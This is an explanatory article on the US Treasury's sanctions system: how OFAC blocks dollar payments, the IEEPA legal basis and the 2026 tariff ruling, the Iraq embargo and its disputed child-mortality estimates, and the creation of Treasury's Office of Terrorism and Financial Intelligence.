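# The US Treasury's Sanctions Bureaucracy and Its Capacity to Use Finance as a Weapon

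## How US financial sanctions work and who runs them

Economic sanctions are restrictions that a government puts on dealings with a foreign country, company or person for reasons of foreign policy or national security. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) is the main office in charge of US sanctions. It publishes the SDN list of "Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons", with whom Americans may not deal. In October 2021 OFAC was running 37 sanctions programmes, according to *The Treasury 2021 Sanctions Review* (2021).

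Financial sanctions restrict money and accounts, while trade embargoes restrict goods. US sanctions reach far because companies all over the world price and settle their trade in dollars, even when no American is buying or selling. Most of those payments pass through a bank in the United States at some point, so the US government can stop a deal between two foreigners by legally barring that bank from processing the payment.

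### One dollar payment through New York

Suppose that an importer in Istanbul owes $2 million to a machine-maker in Seoul. A bank outside the United States normally keeps its dollars in an account at an American bank, known as a correspondent account. The importer's Turkish bank has such an account at one New York bank, and the machine-maker's Korean bank has one at another. The payment then runs like this:

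1. The importer tells its bank in Istanbul to pay. The Turkish bank takes $2 million from the importer's account and sends an instruction to its New York correspondent, usually over SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative whose network carries messages between banks but no money.
2. The New York bank compares the names in the message with OFAC's lists. If nothing matches, it takes $2 million out of the Turkish bank's account.
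3. It passes the sum to the Korean bank's New York correspondent through CHIPS, a clearing system that large banks own, or through Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs.
4. The Korean bank's correspondent makes its own check and credits the Korean bank's account.
5. The Korean bank credits the machine-maker in Seoul.

The dollars never leave the United States. All that has happened is that a Turkish bank now has a smaller claim on an American bank and a Korean bank has a larger one. (If both foreign banks use the same correspondent, it moves the sum between two accounts on its own books.)

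US sanctions stop the payment while it is in New York. If OFAC has listed the machine-maker, the American bank that spots the name may neither complete the payment nor return it. The bank must put the $2 million into a frozen account and report this to OFAC within ten business days. The importer loses the use of the money and still owes the invoice. US rules also forbid some deals in which no listed person has an interest in the funds, such as some trade with Iran. In those cases the bank refuses the payment, returns it, and again files a report.

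Private banks, rather than OFAC, screen payments. They do so at their own expense because OFAC can fine them for letting a forbidden payment through, even by innocent mistake. A foreign bank that deletes a customer's name from a payment message to avoid detection also breaks US law, since the statute behind most sanctions forbids causing someone else to violate them.

### The main kinds of sanction, and licences

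Putting the $2 million into a frozen account is an example of blocking, which falls short of confiscation. As the US Treasury explains, the owner keeps title and the money sits in an interest-bearing account at a US institution, but nobody may transfer it or exercise an owner's rights over it without OFAC's permission.

Sanctions differ in how much of a country they cover. Comprehensive sanctions forbid commercial activity with a whole country. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives Iran and Cuba as examples in *Economic Sanctions* (2020). Targeted sanctions apply to particular people and organisations. The Somalia programme, for instance, applies to those who threaten that country's peace or stability and leaves other Somalis free to trade with Americans. Sectoral sanctions, such as those on Russian banks and energy firms, are targeted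 sanctions that can restrict certain dealings with a firm without blocking it.

They also differ in whom they bind. Primary sanctions apply to US persons and to transactions with some other link to the United States. US persons are citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone on US soil. The frozen payment to Seoul fell under primary sanctions. If the importer had paid in euros through a bank in Frankfurt, the money could have moved without any American handling it, and in that case primary sanctions would not have applied.

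Secondary sanctions fill that gap by threatening foreigners with penalties for doing business with a sanctions target, even if the business has no American link. The United States can list the foreigner too or, if the foreigner is a bank, forbid American banks to hold its correspondent account. GAO cites the Treasury's listing in February 2017 of 13 people and 12 entities for their part in Iran's ballistic missile programme or their ties to the Qods Force, the foreign-operations arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Even if the Frankfurt bank in the example has obeyed every law that binds it, it has to decide whether keeping one customer is worth the risk of losing its account in New York.

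OFAC can also issue licences for transactions that sanctions would otherwise forbid. A general licence covers a type of transaction for a whole class of people, who don't have to apply for it. General licences let Americans sell food, medicine and medical devices to Iran, for example. A specific licence covers one transaction by one applicant. The importer in Istanbul could apply for one to get its $2 million back. OFAC told GAO that foreign policy and national security guide many licensing decisions, and it must often consult the State Department and other agencies before making them.

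### From statute to list

OFAC's power to freeze assets comes from Congress, which grants it to the President, who delegates it to the Treasury.

Its oldest source is the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, a wartime law. Congress widened it in the 1930s so that a president could declare an emergency in peacetime and control both foreign and domestic transactions (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*). In the 1970s, congressional committees found that the country had been in a state of emergency for more than forty years. Congress responded with two laws meant to restrain presidents. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 set rules for declaring, renewing and ending emergencies. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) set out what a president may do to foreign property and trade during an emergency.

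Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the President must first find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to US security, foreign policy or the economy, coming wholly or largely from abroad, and declare a national emergency over it. The President's powers then include investigating, regulating, preventing or prohibiting the transfer, withdrawal, import or export of any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A dollar balance at a New York bank is property, so if a Korean bank or its customer has a claim on it, the President can use these powers to stop a payment to Seoul.

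The sanctions on human rights abusers illustrate how the process works. In December 2017 President Trump declared an emergency over serious human rights abuse and corruption around the world and issued Executive Order 13818, relying on IEEPA and the Global Magnitsky Act, which Congress had passed the year before. Under the order, the Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the Attorney General, decides who is responsible for such abuse or complicit in it, and those people's US assets are then frozen. OFAC wrote regulations to carry out the order, with definitions, licences and penalties. Finally, OFAC publishes the names on a list, and American banks must immediately begin blocking those people's payments. OFAC can add more names without a new law or executive order.

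The United States also carries out sanctions that the UN Security Council has made mandatory under Article 41 of the UN Charter, using authority from the United Nations Participation Act of 1945. In other cases, Congress has passed laws directing the President to use IEEPA's powers against particular targets.

The limits Congress set in the 1970s have not worked well. By 1 September 2025, presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA, and 46 were still in force, according to an updated count by Casey and colleagues. The early ones targeted foreign states and governments. Later presidents used the same power against terrorists, hackers and people associated with the International Criminal Court. The first emergency, which President Carter declared on 14 November 1979 during the Iran hostage crisis, is still in force. Its latest renewal in the Brennan Center's June 2026 list, *Declared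 National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, is dated 5 November 2025.

Congress had meant to keep the power to end a national emergency by a vote of both chambers, without the President's signature. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down such legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha*. Congress now needs a joint resolution, which the President can veto, so in practice it needs two-thirds of each chamber. Until 2023, it had never tried to end an emergency declared under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA).

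### How far IEEPA reaches after the 2026 tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the words "regulate" and "importation" in the statute do not authorize the president to impose tariffs.

The majority's reasoning leaves ordinary sanctions legally secure, because the justices used them to show what the statute is for. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that each of the nine verbs in the clause covers something a president might do in "sanctioning foreign actors" or in controlling Americans engaged in foreign trade. His examples included a 1995 order that prohibited transactions with people threatening the Middle East peace process. In a separate opinion, Justice Kagan paired the nine verbs with the eleven kinds of dealing that follow them and got 99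 permitted actions. She read 98 of them as plainly letting a president penalise, restrict or control foreign commerce without raising revenue; a tariff would have been the only exception. Justice Jackson concluded from the 1977 committee reports that Congress had meant to grant a power to "freeze and control foreign property transactions", a phrase quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026).

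The clearest loss is the power to charge money. Under Lawfare's (2026) reading, the decision rules out tariffs and, it seems, any other financial exaction under IEEPA. If that is right, a president can forbid a transfer to a foreign bank but cannot impose a levy on it. The Court also declined to say where the power to regulate imports ends.

Lawyers disagree more about the "major questions" doctrine, under which courts look for clear authority from Congress before accepting that an agency or president has a power of great economic or political significance. Roberts applied it to the tariffs and refused to exempt emergencies or foreign affairs. *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, concludes that opponents of sanctions and export restrictions can now make the same argument.

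Challengers to sanctions can raise the major questions doctrine, but they would struggle to win a majority for it. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's tariff opinion that relied on the doctrine, so that part doesn't bind lower courts. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the doctrine unnecessary, and the three dissenters wanted an exception for foreign affairs. Roberts himself tied his argument to tariffs, a power that the Constitution gives to Congress alone, and did not address other foreign-affairs powers. He also noted, as a point against the tariffs, that no earlier president had used IEEPA to impose them. Asset freezes, by contrast, date back to the law's first use, when it blocked Iranian government property.

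A novel measure is more vulnerable in court, especially if it affects Americans. Elena Chachko's *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law* places the tariff case in a series of decisions in which judges have become less willing to defer to a president's emergency actions. Federal courts blocked the first Trump administration's 2020 orders against the Chinese-owned apps TikTok and WeChat because IEEPA exempts "informational materials", which the judges held to include such platforms. Chachko also notes that American companies are more likely to win such cases because they can afford long litigation and use every constitutional argument, while a foreigner with few ties to the United States has far fewer arguments available. Most people on OFAC's lists are foreigners of this kind, so judges' new scepticism may not help them much.

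### Who does what

OFAC shares the work of sanctions with many other agencies. GAO found that ten agencies besides the Treasury, State and Commerce had a role: four departments and six financial regulators. The table shows how the work was divided, according to GAO's review and the Treasury's own 2021 account.

| Body | Part in sanctions |
|---|---|
| White House (National Security Council) | Shapes, with State, the foreign policy aims that sanctions serve |
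| State Department | Gives foreign policy guidance, seeks other governments' cooperation, and leads some designations itself, including those of foreign terrorist organisations |
| Treasury: OFAC | Designates targets, writes regulations, issues licences, investigates breaches and imposes civil penalties |
| Treasury: intelligence office and Financial Crimes Enforcement Network | Search financial records and intelligence reports for possible targets and violators |
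| Commerce Department: Bureau of Industry and Security | Controls exports of goods and technology, and licenses them |
| Justice Department | Investigates and prosecutes criminal violations |
| Homeland Security | Stops shipments at the border and investigates violators |
| Defense Department | Reviews proposed sanctions and makes recommendations |
| Energy Department | Supplies technical analysis on nuclear and other weapons |
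| Six financial regulators | Examine whether banks, brokers and other firms comply |

OFAC is part of the Treasury's Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence (TFI), which the Treasury says has over 1,000 employees. OFAC depends on the State Department at nearly every stage of its work. In April 2019, a single State Department office was coordinating the department's role in 25 of the 30 sanctions programmes then active. Where a law or executive order does not specify each agency's role, the agencies settle it among themselves.

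Commerce runs a parallel system with its own lists and licences. Its best-known tool is the Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive controlled American goods or technology. A committee chaired by Commerce, with officials from State, Defense and Energy, decides who goes on it. A listed company may still hold and receive dollars unless OFAC has also blocked it.

Examiners from the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and other bank regulators generally review a bank's sanctions controls during the same visit as its money-laundering controls. Several of these regulators have signed an agreement to tell OFAC about any apparent violation that a bank has failed to report and any serious weakness in its controls. Some can also impose their own penalties, so a New York bank that misses a name on the sanctions list may face penalties from both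 its supervisor and OFAC.

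## From the Iraq embargo to targeted sanctions, 1990 to 2003

OFAC grew out of Foreign Funds Control, a unit the Treasury set up in April 1940, after Germany invaded Norway, to freeze the dollar holdings of people in occupied countries. The freeze was meant to stop Germany from forcing the owners to bring the money home and then seizing it. After the United States entered the war, the unit also blocked enemy assets and prohibited trade with the Axis powers, according to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026). It helped run the Proclaimed List of Certain Blocked Nationals, a blacklist of people and firms. The Treasury abolished the unit in 1947.

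The Treasury resumed this work during the Korean War. In December 1950, after China had intervened, President Truman declared a national emergency and blocked all Chinese and North Korean assets under US jurisdiction. According to the National Archives' *Records of the Office of Foreign Assets Control*, the Treasury created only a division inside its Office of International Finance, and that division did not become a separate office until October 1962, though OFAC dates its founding to December 1950. The division mainly looked after the frozen property of the two countries. Over the next decades, the United States also sanctioned Cuba, Vietnam, Iran and Libya. The targets were still mostly states, though OFAC named some individuals and companies, typically as fronts for an embargoed government.

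### The embargo on Iraq

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. President George H. W. Bush froze Iraqi government property in the United States the same day. Four days later, in *Resolution 661 (1990)*, the UN Security Council ordered every state to stop all imports from Iraq and occupied Kuwait, all sales to them, and all transfers of funds to the Iraqi government or to businesses in either country. The resolution exempted medical supplies and, "in humanitarian circumstances", food. Thirteen members voted for it, and Cuba and Yemen abstained.

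A US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait early in 1991, but the UN Security Council kept the embargo and made lifting the oil ban conditional on Iraq giving up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had been importing about 70% of its food. *Sanctions Sometimes Smart* (Drezner 2011), a review of the research, cites estimates that the economy shrank by roughly half, that Iraq lost between $175 billion and $250 billion in possible oil revenue, and that a family's monthly food cost 250 times as much after five years.

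The Security Council tried to relieve civilians without giving Saddam Hussein's government any cash. Iraq rejected a first offer of limited oil sales in 1991. It accepted a second in May 1996, and the first supplies under this "oil-for-food" programme arrived in March 1997. Iraq's state oil company sold oil to buyers of its own choosing, at prices that UN overseers checked. The buyers paid into a UN-controlled account at the New York branch of the French bank BNP. Iraq chose suppliers of food, medicine and equipment, and a committee of Council members reviewed the contracts. Any member could put a contract on hold, and the United States often did so if the goods might have a military use. The UN paid suppliers from the account, and inspectors checked the goods at the border.

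According to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Fact Sheet*, 59% of the oil money in the programme's last years bought supplies for central and southern Iraq and 13% bought supplies for the Kurdish north. Another 25% went to victims of the invasion of Kuwait, and the rest paid for UN administration and weapons inspections. The Council at first capped sales at $2 billion every six months, then raised the cap to $5.26 billion in 1998 and removed it in December 1999. According to the UN office, the monthly food ration provided about 1,200 kilocalories per person per day in 1996 and 2,200 in 2002.

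Because Iraq could choose its trading partners, it could demand bribes from them. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Manipulation of the Oil-for-Food Programme by the Iraqi Regime* (2005) details the results of an inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. From 1999 Iraq charged suppliers inflated fees for inland transport, and from 2000 it generally demanded a further 10% of a contract's value. Suppliers often raised their prices to cover the bribe, so the UN unwittingly paid it from its account. Oil buyers paid a secret surcharge, usually of 10 to 30 cents a barrel, into Iraqi-controlled accounts in Jordan and Lebanon or in cash at Iraqi embassies. The government made about $1.8 billion in these ways, compared with $64.2 billion in oil sales.

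Iraq made far more by smuggling oil outside the programme. The Independent Inquiry Committee's *Iraq Oil-for-Food Programme* values this oil at $10.99 billion. Security Council members knew about much of this trade. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq*, a 2007 review, notes that successive US administrations issued yearly waivers exempting Turkey and Jordan, both US partners, from American penalties for breaking the embargo.

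### The dispute over child deaths

The best-known estimate of the embargo's toll, half a million dead children, was almost certainly far too high. The demographers Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, trace an early version to a small survey in Baghdad in 1995, for which the Iraqi government supplied the field staff. Two researchers used the results to estimate that sanctions had caused 567,000 child deaths. When interviewers returned with outside supervisors in 1996 and 1997, they could not confirm many of the reported deaths, and some turned out to have been miscarriages or stillbirths. One of the researchers published this correction, but few people noticed. Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador to the UN, had already told a television interviewer in May 1996 that even if half a million children had died, "the price is worth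 it".

A much larger survey in 1999 seemed to settle the matter. The UN children's agency, UNICEF, ran it jointly with the Iraqi government in the centre and south, where some 85% of Iraqis lived. Female interviewers with medical training visited nearly 24,000 households there and asked mothers about every child they had borne. UNICEF's *Iraq surveys show 'humanitarian emergency'* (1999) reported that deaths before the age of five had risen from 56 per 1,000 births in 1984–1989 to 131 in 1994–1999.

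UNICEF's figure of half a million child deaths in Iraq was an estimate rather than a count. Its director, Carol Bellamy, said that half a million fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if child mortality had kept falling as fast as it did in the 1980s. Measured against a constant mortality rate, the same data give about 400,000 additional deaths. Bellamy cited the effects of war, as well as sanctions, as part of the explanation.

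After the 2003 invasion, three more surveys asked women across Iraq for their birth histories. The UN Development Programme funded one in 2004, and UNICEF worked with Iraqi authorities on the others in 2006 and 2011. None showed a large rise in child mortality after 1990. All three put the rate for 1995–2000 at about 40 per 1,000, less than a third of the 1999 figure. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the 1999 data to get sanctions lifted.

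Their evidence for the rigging is indirect. They cannot say whether officials changed the answers during the interviews or while entering the data. UNICEF said in 1999 that it had full access to the records and that independent experts had found no major problems. Other researchers defended the high estimates. *Diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections prevalence and risk factors among under-five children* reports estimates from both sides, with one team calculating 380,000 to 480,000 excess deaths for 1991–1998 and another finding no more than 68,000 for 1991–1996. The Geneva International Centre for Justice, a campaign group, attacks the 2017 article in *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*.

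The later surveys may also have missed deaths, because women often fail to report children who died long ago. The organisers of the 2004 survey were worried enough about this to interview every household again, but the second round still gave low rates. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the gap in the late 1990s either, because the 1999 survey showed the death rate in the centre and south still rising in 1998, only six years before the 2004 interviews. The UN itself accepted much lower mortality figures in 2009, and raised its estimate of Iraqi life expectancy for 2000–2005 from 57 years to 70.

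Although the survey was false, Dyson and Cetorelli accept that the embargo greatly reduced Iraq's ability to import food and medicine. They think that rationing and smuggling softened the effect. Child mortality in Iraq also fell much more slowly than in neighbouring countries, though the slowdown began in the early 1980s, before the embargo. Both sides of the argument over Iraq used the inflated figure. Opponents of sanctions cited it, and in 2010 Tony Blair told Britain's Iraq Inquiry that child mortality had dropped from 130 to 40 per 1,000 because Saddam Hussein was gone.

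### Designing narrower sanctions

Governments in the late 1990s did not know that the figure was wrong. To them, the embargo appeared to be killing huge numbers of children while leaving Saddam Hussein in power. Researchers' explanation, as Drezner summarises it, was that an embargo makes goods scarce, and a dictator who controls the scarce goods can reward supporters with them. In theory, sanctioning those supporters directly would give them a reason to press for a change of policy. The idea also suited the Security Council's permanent members, because it let the United States and Britain keep sanctions as a tool while Russia, China and France protected their trade.

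Three European governments then organised meetings of diplomats, bankers, lawyers and academics to work out the details.

- **Interlaken Process (Switzerland).** Seminars in March 1998 and March 1999 dealt with asset freezes. They led to a manual in 2001, according to SECO's *Smart sanctions*, a page from the Swiss economic affairs secretariat. The manual contained model wording for a Security Council resolution, including definitions of the funds to freeze and exceptions for living costs. It also explained what laws and administrative bodies a country would need to carry out a freeze.
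- **Bonn-Berlin Process (Germany).** This covered arms embargoes, travel bans and restrictions on flights. The organisers, who included the research centre BICC, drafted model texts for these measures as well.
- **Stockholm Process (Sweden).** Starting in late 2001, it asked how governments could put such measures into practice and monitor them, as Uppsala University's *The Stockholm Process* describes. Its 2003 report gave advice on UN monitoring, on help for states with weak administrations and on ways to counter evasion.

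The Council changed the Iraq embargo along similar lines. From July 2002, UN weapons inspectors checked export contracts against a list of goods with possible military uses, and the sanctions committee had to decide only on listed goods. The Council lifted civilian sanctions in May 2003, after the US-led invasion.

A national government could freeze accounts under the model texts only if it had the legal power and the staff to do so. The United States had both, and since 1995 it had used them against terrorists and drug traffickers as well as governments.

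### From drug traffickers to terrorists

In January 1995 President Clinton used IEEPA to block the property of groups and people who threatened the Middle East peace process. In October he used it against Colombian drug traffickers through Executive Order 12978, which named four leaders of the Cali cartel and let the Treasury add anyone who gave them material help, acted for them or belonged to their business network. OFAC traced the cartel's money into ordinary Colombian companies, including the large pharmacy chain Drogas La Rebaja, and listed those too. Americans could still trade with Colombia, but suppliers now had to know who owned their Colombian customers.

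Congress extended the model to traffickers worldwide in the Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Designation Act of December 1999. The Act requires the President to report the names of major foreign traffickers by 1 June each year and lets the Treasury list their helpers and companies. Because the Act grants its own authority, the President does not have to declare a national emergency to use it.

President George W. Bush applied the same method to terrorism on 23 September 2001, twelve days after the attacks on New York and Washington. Executive Order 13224 initially listed 27 names, including al-Qaeda and Osama bin Laden. It was wider than the 1995 terrorism order because it covered terrorism anywhere that threatened Americans or US interests, and because it applied to people who gave money or services to those on the list or were "otherwise associated with" them. The order also prohibited donations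 of food and medicine to listed parties, which IEEPA normally exempts from sanctions. When he announced it, Bush warned foreign banks that they could lose access to the US financial system if they refused to help.

### Do targeted sanctions work as well, and hurt fewer people?

In a 2011 review, Drezner judged targeted sanctions more favorably on humanitarian grounds than on effectiveness. Studies he cites found that embargoes tend to increase repression in authoritarian countries, and that people's physical security suffers more under comprehensive sanctions than under targeted ones. But two studies found that comprehensive embargoes ended civil wars sooner, which could save more lives than a narrower measure that let the fighting continue.

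Drezner found no systematic evidence that targeted sanctions won more concessions than comprehensive ones, and some evidence that they won fewer. Arms embargoes changed a target's behaviour less than 8% of the time. Financial sanctions had a better record than trade sanctions, but that finding came from cases before 1990, most of them cuts in aid. Libya, the standard success story, gave up terrorism and its weapons programmes under a mixture of sanctions, secret talks and fear of invasion. Drezner attributed the weak results to targeted sanctions relying on unhappy elites alone, while a full embargo can also work through public unrest.

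These comparisons are rough, partly because governments choose different sanctions for different disputes. Scholars also disagree about how often sanctions succeed. One team counted 34% of cases as successes, but a critic who re-examined the same cases accepted only about 5%. Much also depends on what counts as success. Iraq's government resisted the UN's demands for years, yet Drezner credits the embargo with denying it the means to develop weapons of mass destruction. In *Targeted Sanctions* (2016), a study of UN cases since the early 1990s, Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho judged that targeted sanctions had changed the target's behaviour in about a tenth of episodes but had constrained what it could do in more than a quarter.

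Newer research casts more doubt on the humanitarian advantage of targeted sanctions. *Targeted sanctions in a world of global finance* (Drezner, 2015) argues that financial sanctions can now cost a country about as much as an embargo with fewer side effects, but leaves open whether they spare the population. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) compares death rates in 152 countries from 1971 to 2021. It estimates that sanctions imposed by the United States or the EU without the UN caused about 564,000 deaths a year between 2012 and 2021, with a range of 368,000 to 761,000. American sanctions accounted for most of this effect, while UN sanctions had no statistically detectable effect.

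Rodríguez and colleagues used statistical methods to separate the effect of sanctions from that of the crises that provoke them. Death rates were not rising unusually before sanctions began, which supports their conclusion. However, their main "economic" category combines trade and financial restrictions, so we cannot tell from the headline figure whether freezing a few officials' accounts is safer than an embargo. They think sanctions kill by cutting government revenue for public health, leaving countries short of foreign currency for food and medicine, and making it harder for aid groups to operate. These mechanisms suggest that freezing a general's savings would do little harm. A central bank or a state oil company is also a single name on a sanctions list, but freezing its assets could do a great deal of harm.

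## The founding of Treasury's Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence, 2001 to 2005

By the time of al-Qaeda's attacks on 11 September 2001, OFAC had been looking for Osama bin Laden's money for three years and had frozen very little of it. President Clinton had imposed IEEPA sanctions on bin Laden and al-Qaeda in August 1998, after the group bombed two US embassies in East Africa. OFAC gathered no intelligence of its own, and the agencies that did had little to offer. Most al-Qaeda money moved from Gulf donors to Afghanistan by courier or through hawalas, informal brokers who transfer value outside the banking system, so it never came within US jurisdiction. The *Monograph on Terrorist Financing*, a 9/11 Commission staff study by Roth, Greenburg and Wille, also reports that the "then-obscure" OFAC met indifference from senior Treasury officials.

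A plan to give OFAC better intelligence had stalled before the attacks of September 11, 2001. In 2000 a national commission on terrorism recommended a centre at OFAC where analysts would track terrorists' assets using material from every agency. The CIA thought the centre would duplicate its own work and refused to house it temporarily. The Treasury was reluctant to build a secure facility or to let OFAC see intelligence directly. The centre did not open until after the attacks, according to *Government Efforts Before and After the September 11 Attacks*, a chapter of a 9/11 Commission staff study. The Treasury's 50-page money-laundering strategy for 2001, issued that September, did not discuss terrorist financing.

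Within weeks of the September 11 attacks, President Bush told the Treasury to guide the government's campaign against terrorist finance. In October, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, including bank regulations it had largely rejected before the attacks. Section 311 of the Act lets the Treasury Secretary declare a foreign bank or country a "primary money laundering concern" and order American banks to close its correspondent accounts.

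### The Treasury loses its investigators

Meanwhile, the Treasury lost most of its law-enforcement agents. In January 2003 the government broke up the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms and moved its work on guns and explosives to the Justice Department. On 1 March the Customs Service and the Secret Service joined the new Department of Homeland Security. The Secret Service had been part of the Treasury since 1865. The Treasury kept the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), OFAC, and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions.

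In *Statement of Joseph M. Myers*, testimony to the Senate Finance Committee, Myers (2004), a former Treasury and White House official, wrote that the reorganisation had "decimated" Treasury enforcement. But he did not want the old arrangement back. He thought headquarters staff had imagined that they supervised the bureaus and had wasted effort competing with the Justice Department for cases, while neglecting work that only the Treasury could do.

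The Treasury's first response, in March 2003, was to set up an Executive Office for Terrorist Financing and Financial Crimes with nine full-time employees, according to Fox News' *New Treasury Office Will Help Cut Terrorist Funds*. Juan Zarate, a former federal prosecutor, led it. According to the announcement, reproduced in the Bahamas Financial Services Board's *Terrorist Financing & Financial Crimes* (2003), he was to report to the Deputy Secretary. That post was vacant, so he temporarily reported to the Treasury's general counsel, David Aufhauser, who also chaired the White House committee on terrorist financing. The Executive Office developed policy, gave guidance to FinCEN and represented the United States at international bodies.

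The Executive Office's first large task, which had little to do with al-Qaeda, was to lead a worldwide search for Saddam Hussein's assets. Bush ordered the search on 20 March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq began. IRS agents interviewed more than 80 people in Iraq, from ministry officials to the labourers who had buried Saddam's dollars. By April 2004 the searchers had identified almost $2 billion outside the United States and Iraq that governments had not previously frozen. In *Testimony of Samuel W. Bodman, Deputy Secretary U.S. Department of the Treasury* (2004), Bodman cited the search as proof that the Treasury could coordinate other agencies on a national security task.

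### From temporary office to permanent law

Congress created the Treasury's intelligence arm before the Treasury had announced the office that would house it. The Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2004, which became law on 13 December 2003, established the Office of Intelligence and Analysis (OIA). The OIA receives, analyses and passes on foreign intelligence related to the Treasury's work, and is led by an assistant secretary appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, under the U.S. Code's *Title 31—Money and Finance*. Around the same time, the two leading members of the Senate Banking Committee, Richard Shelby and Paul Sarbanes, exchanged letters with Treasury Secretary John Snow about a wider reorganisation.

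The Treasury announced the Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence (TFI) on 8 March 2004. Two days later, the White House's *Personnel Announcement* (2004) named Stuart Levey, who was then coordinating counterterrorism work at the Justice Department, as Bush's choice to run it. Snow formally established TFI on 28 April by signing Treasury Order 105-17, *Establishment of the Office of Terrorism and Financial Intelligence* (U.S. Treasury, 2004), which also cancelled the order that had created the Executive Office.

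The Senate confirmed Levey on 21 July, according to his official U.S. Treasury biography, *Stuart A. Levey*. The U.S. Treasury's *Swearing-In Ceremony for Under Secretary Levey* (2004) shows that he was sworn in on 13 September, though the July date is sometimes given for the swearing-in.

Until an appropriations act of 8 December 2004 put TFI into permanent law, the office rested mainly on an order that a later Secretary could have cancelled, as Snow had cancelled the previous one. The act also changed Levey's title from Under Secretary for Enforcement to Under Secretary for Terrorism and Financial Crimes, although the Treasury uses "Terrorism and Financial Intelligence". Under the U.S. Code's *Terrorism and financial intelligence*, the under secretary must notify the banking committees of both chambers before any reorganisation of the Treasury's work on money laundering and terrorist finance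 takes effect.

### One under secretary, five organisations

The under secretary reports to the Treasury Secretary through the Deputy Secretary. Five organisations answer to the under secretary:

| Organisation | Reports to the under secretary | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Terrorist Financing | Through its assistant secretary | Policy, diplomacy and contact with banks |
| OIA | Through its assistant secretary | Intelligence analysis for the whole Treasury |
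| OFAC | Directly | Sanctions lists, licences and civil penalties |
| FinCEN | Directly | Anti-money-laundering rules and banks' reports |
| Executive Office for Asset Forfeiture | Directly | Proceeds of property that federal agents seize and confiscate |

Snow's order had allowed the under secretary to delegate oversight of OFAC and FinCEN to the assistant secretary for terrorist financing. The statute instead requires OFAC to report directly to the under secretary and bars the under secretary from delegating authority over FinCEN.

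Levey told senators that intelligence was the main difference between TFI and the Treasury's old enforcement office. He said the department had belonged to the intelligence community for years but had not been a "completely full partner" (Senate Banking Committee, *Nominations of Stuart A. Levey, Juan C. Zarate, and Carin M. Barth*, 2005).

If OIA's analysts find a foreign bank moving money for a terrorist group, the under secretary can send officials to raise the matter with the bank's home government, ask OFAC to block the bank, or have FinCEN prepare a case under section 311. The Treasury can also leave the account involved open so that investigators can watch it. Before the 2003 reorganisation, the Treasury's under secretary for enforcement had no intelligence office like OIA to guide this choice.

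The under secretary had less control over American banks than over sanctions. FinCEN administers the Bank Secrecy Act, the main law on record-keeping and reporting by banks, but relies on other regulators to examine the banks. In May 2004 FinCEN and one of those regulators fined Riggs Bank $25 million for breaking that law. Levey said at his hearing two months later that the Treasury did not yet know whether Riggs was an isolated case. A plan the Treasury published that morning would require regulators to tell FinCEN about significant violations they found.

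### Why few finance ministries have an intelligence agency

TFI made the Treasury the only finance ministry with a sizeable intelligence function of its own, according to *The Only Finance Ministry in the World* (2025), a policy note from the Japanese bank MUFG. Many countries have a financial intelligence unit that, like FinCEN, collects reports from banks. But OIA's analysts also use secret material from agencies such as the CIA, and they serve officials who can act on it.

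Other countries have probably not copied this mainly because they would gain less from it. A finance ministry can use secret information about a foreign bank if it can threaten to cut that bank off from a currency the bank needs. The United States can make that threat because so many payments for foreign trade pass through New York. Most countries can't, so they have less reason to pay for secure premises and cleared staff, or to duplicate what their spy agencies already do. Even in Washington, the failed plan of 2000 met the same objections about cost and duplication.

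Sanctions also conflict with secrecy. Intelligence officers are used to collecting information for years without acting on it, whereas OFAC has to publish the names of those it sanctions and may then have to defend its decisions in court. After 2001, the 9/11 Commission staff found that policymakers were surprised by how unreliable some of the information behind intelligence assessments was.

### Disputes with the FBI, the CIA and the State Department

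The Treasury and the FBI disagreed about how to handle terrorist money. The Treasury preferred to freeze it quickly. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Financing* describes the FBI's long experience of watching transactions for extended periods to map a criminal network. A freeze stops a payment but warns everyone connected with the account. Levey acknowledged this drawback before he took office, telling senators that watching money was sometimes "more valuable than taking immediate public action to stop it". Zarate defended both methods in September 2004, in *Terrorist Finance Fight Promising, Treasury Official Says*.

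After the attacks, Customs started its own terrorist-finance investigation, Operation Green Quest, and kept it when it moved to Homeland Security. The resulting dispute with the FBI ended in May 2003 with a memorandum that made the FBI the lead agency for such investigations. Former Customs investigators also caused friction with the Treasury. In 2004 their new agency was making unannounced visits to banks to build relationships with them, and Levey conceded that it had apparently not coordinated the visits with the Treasury.

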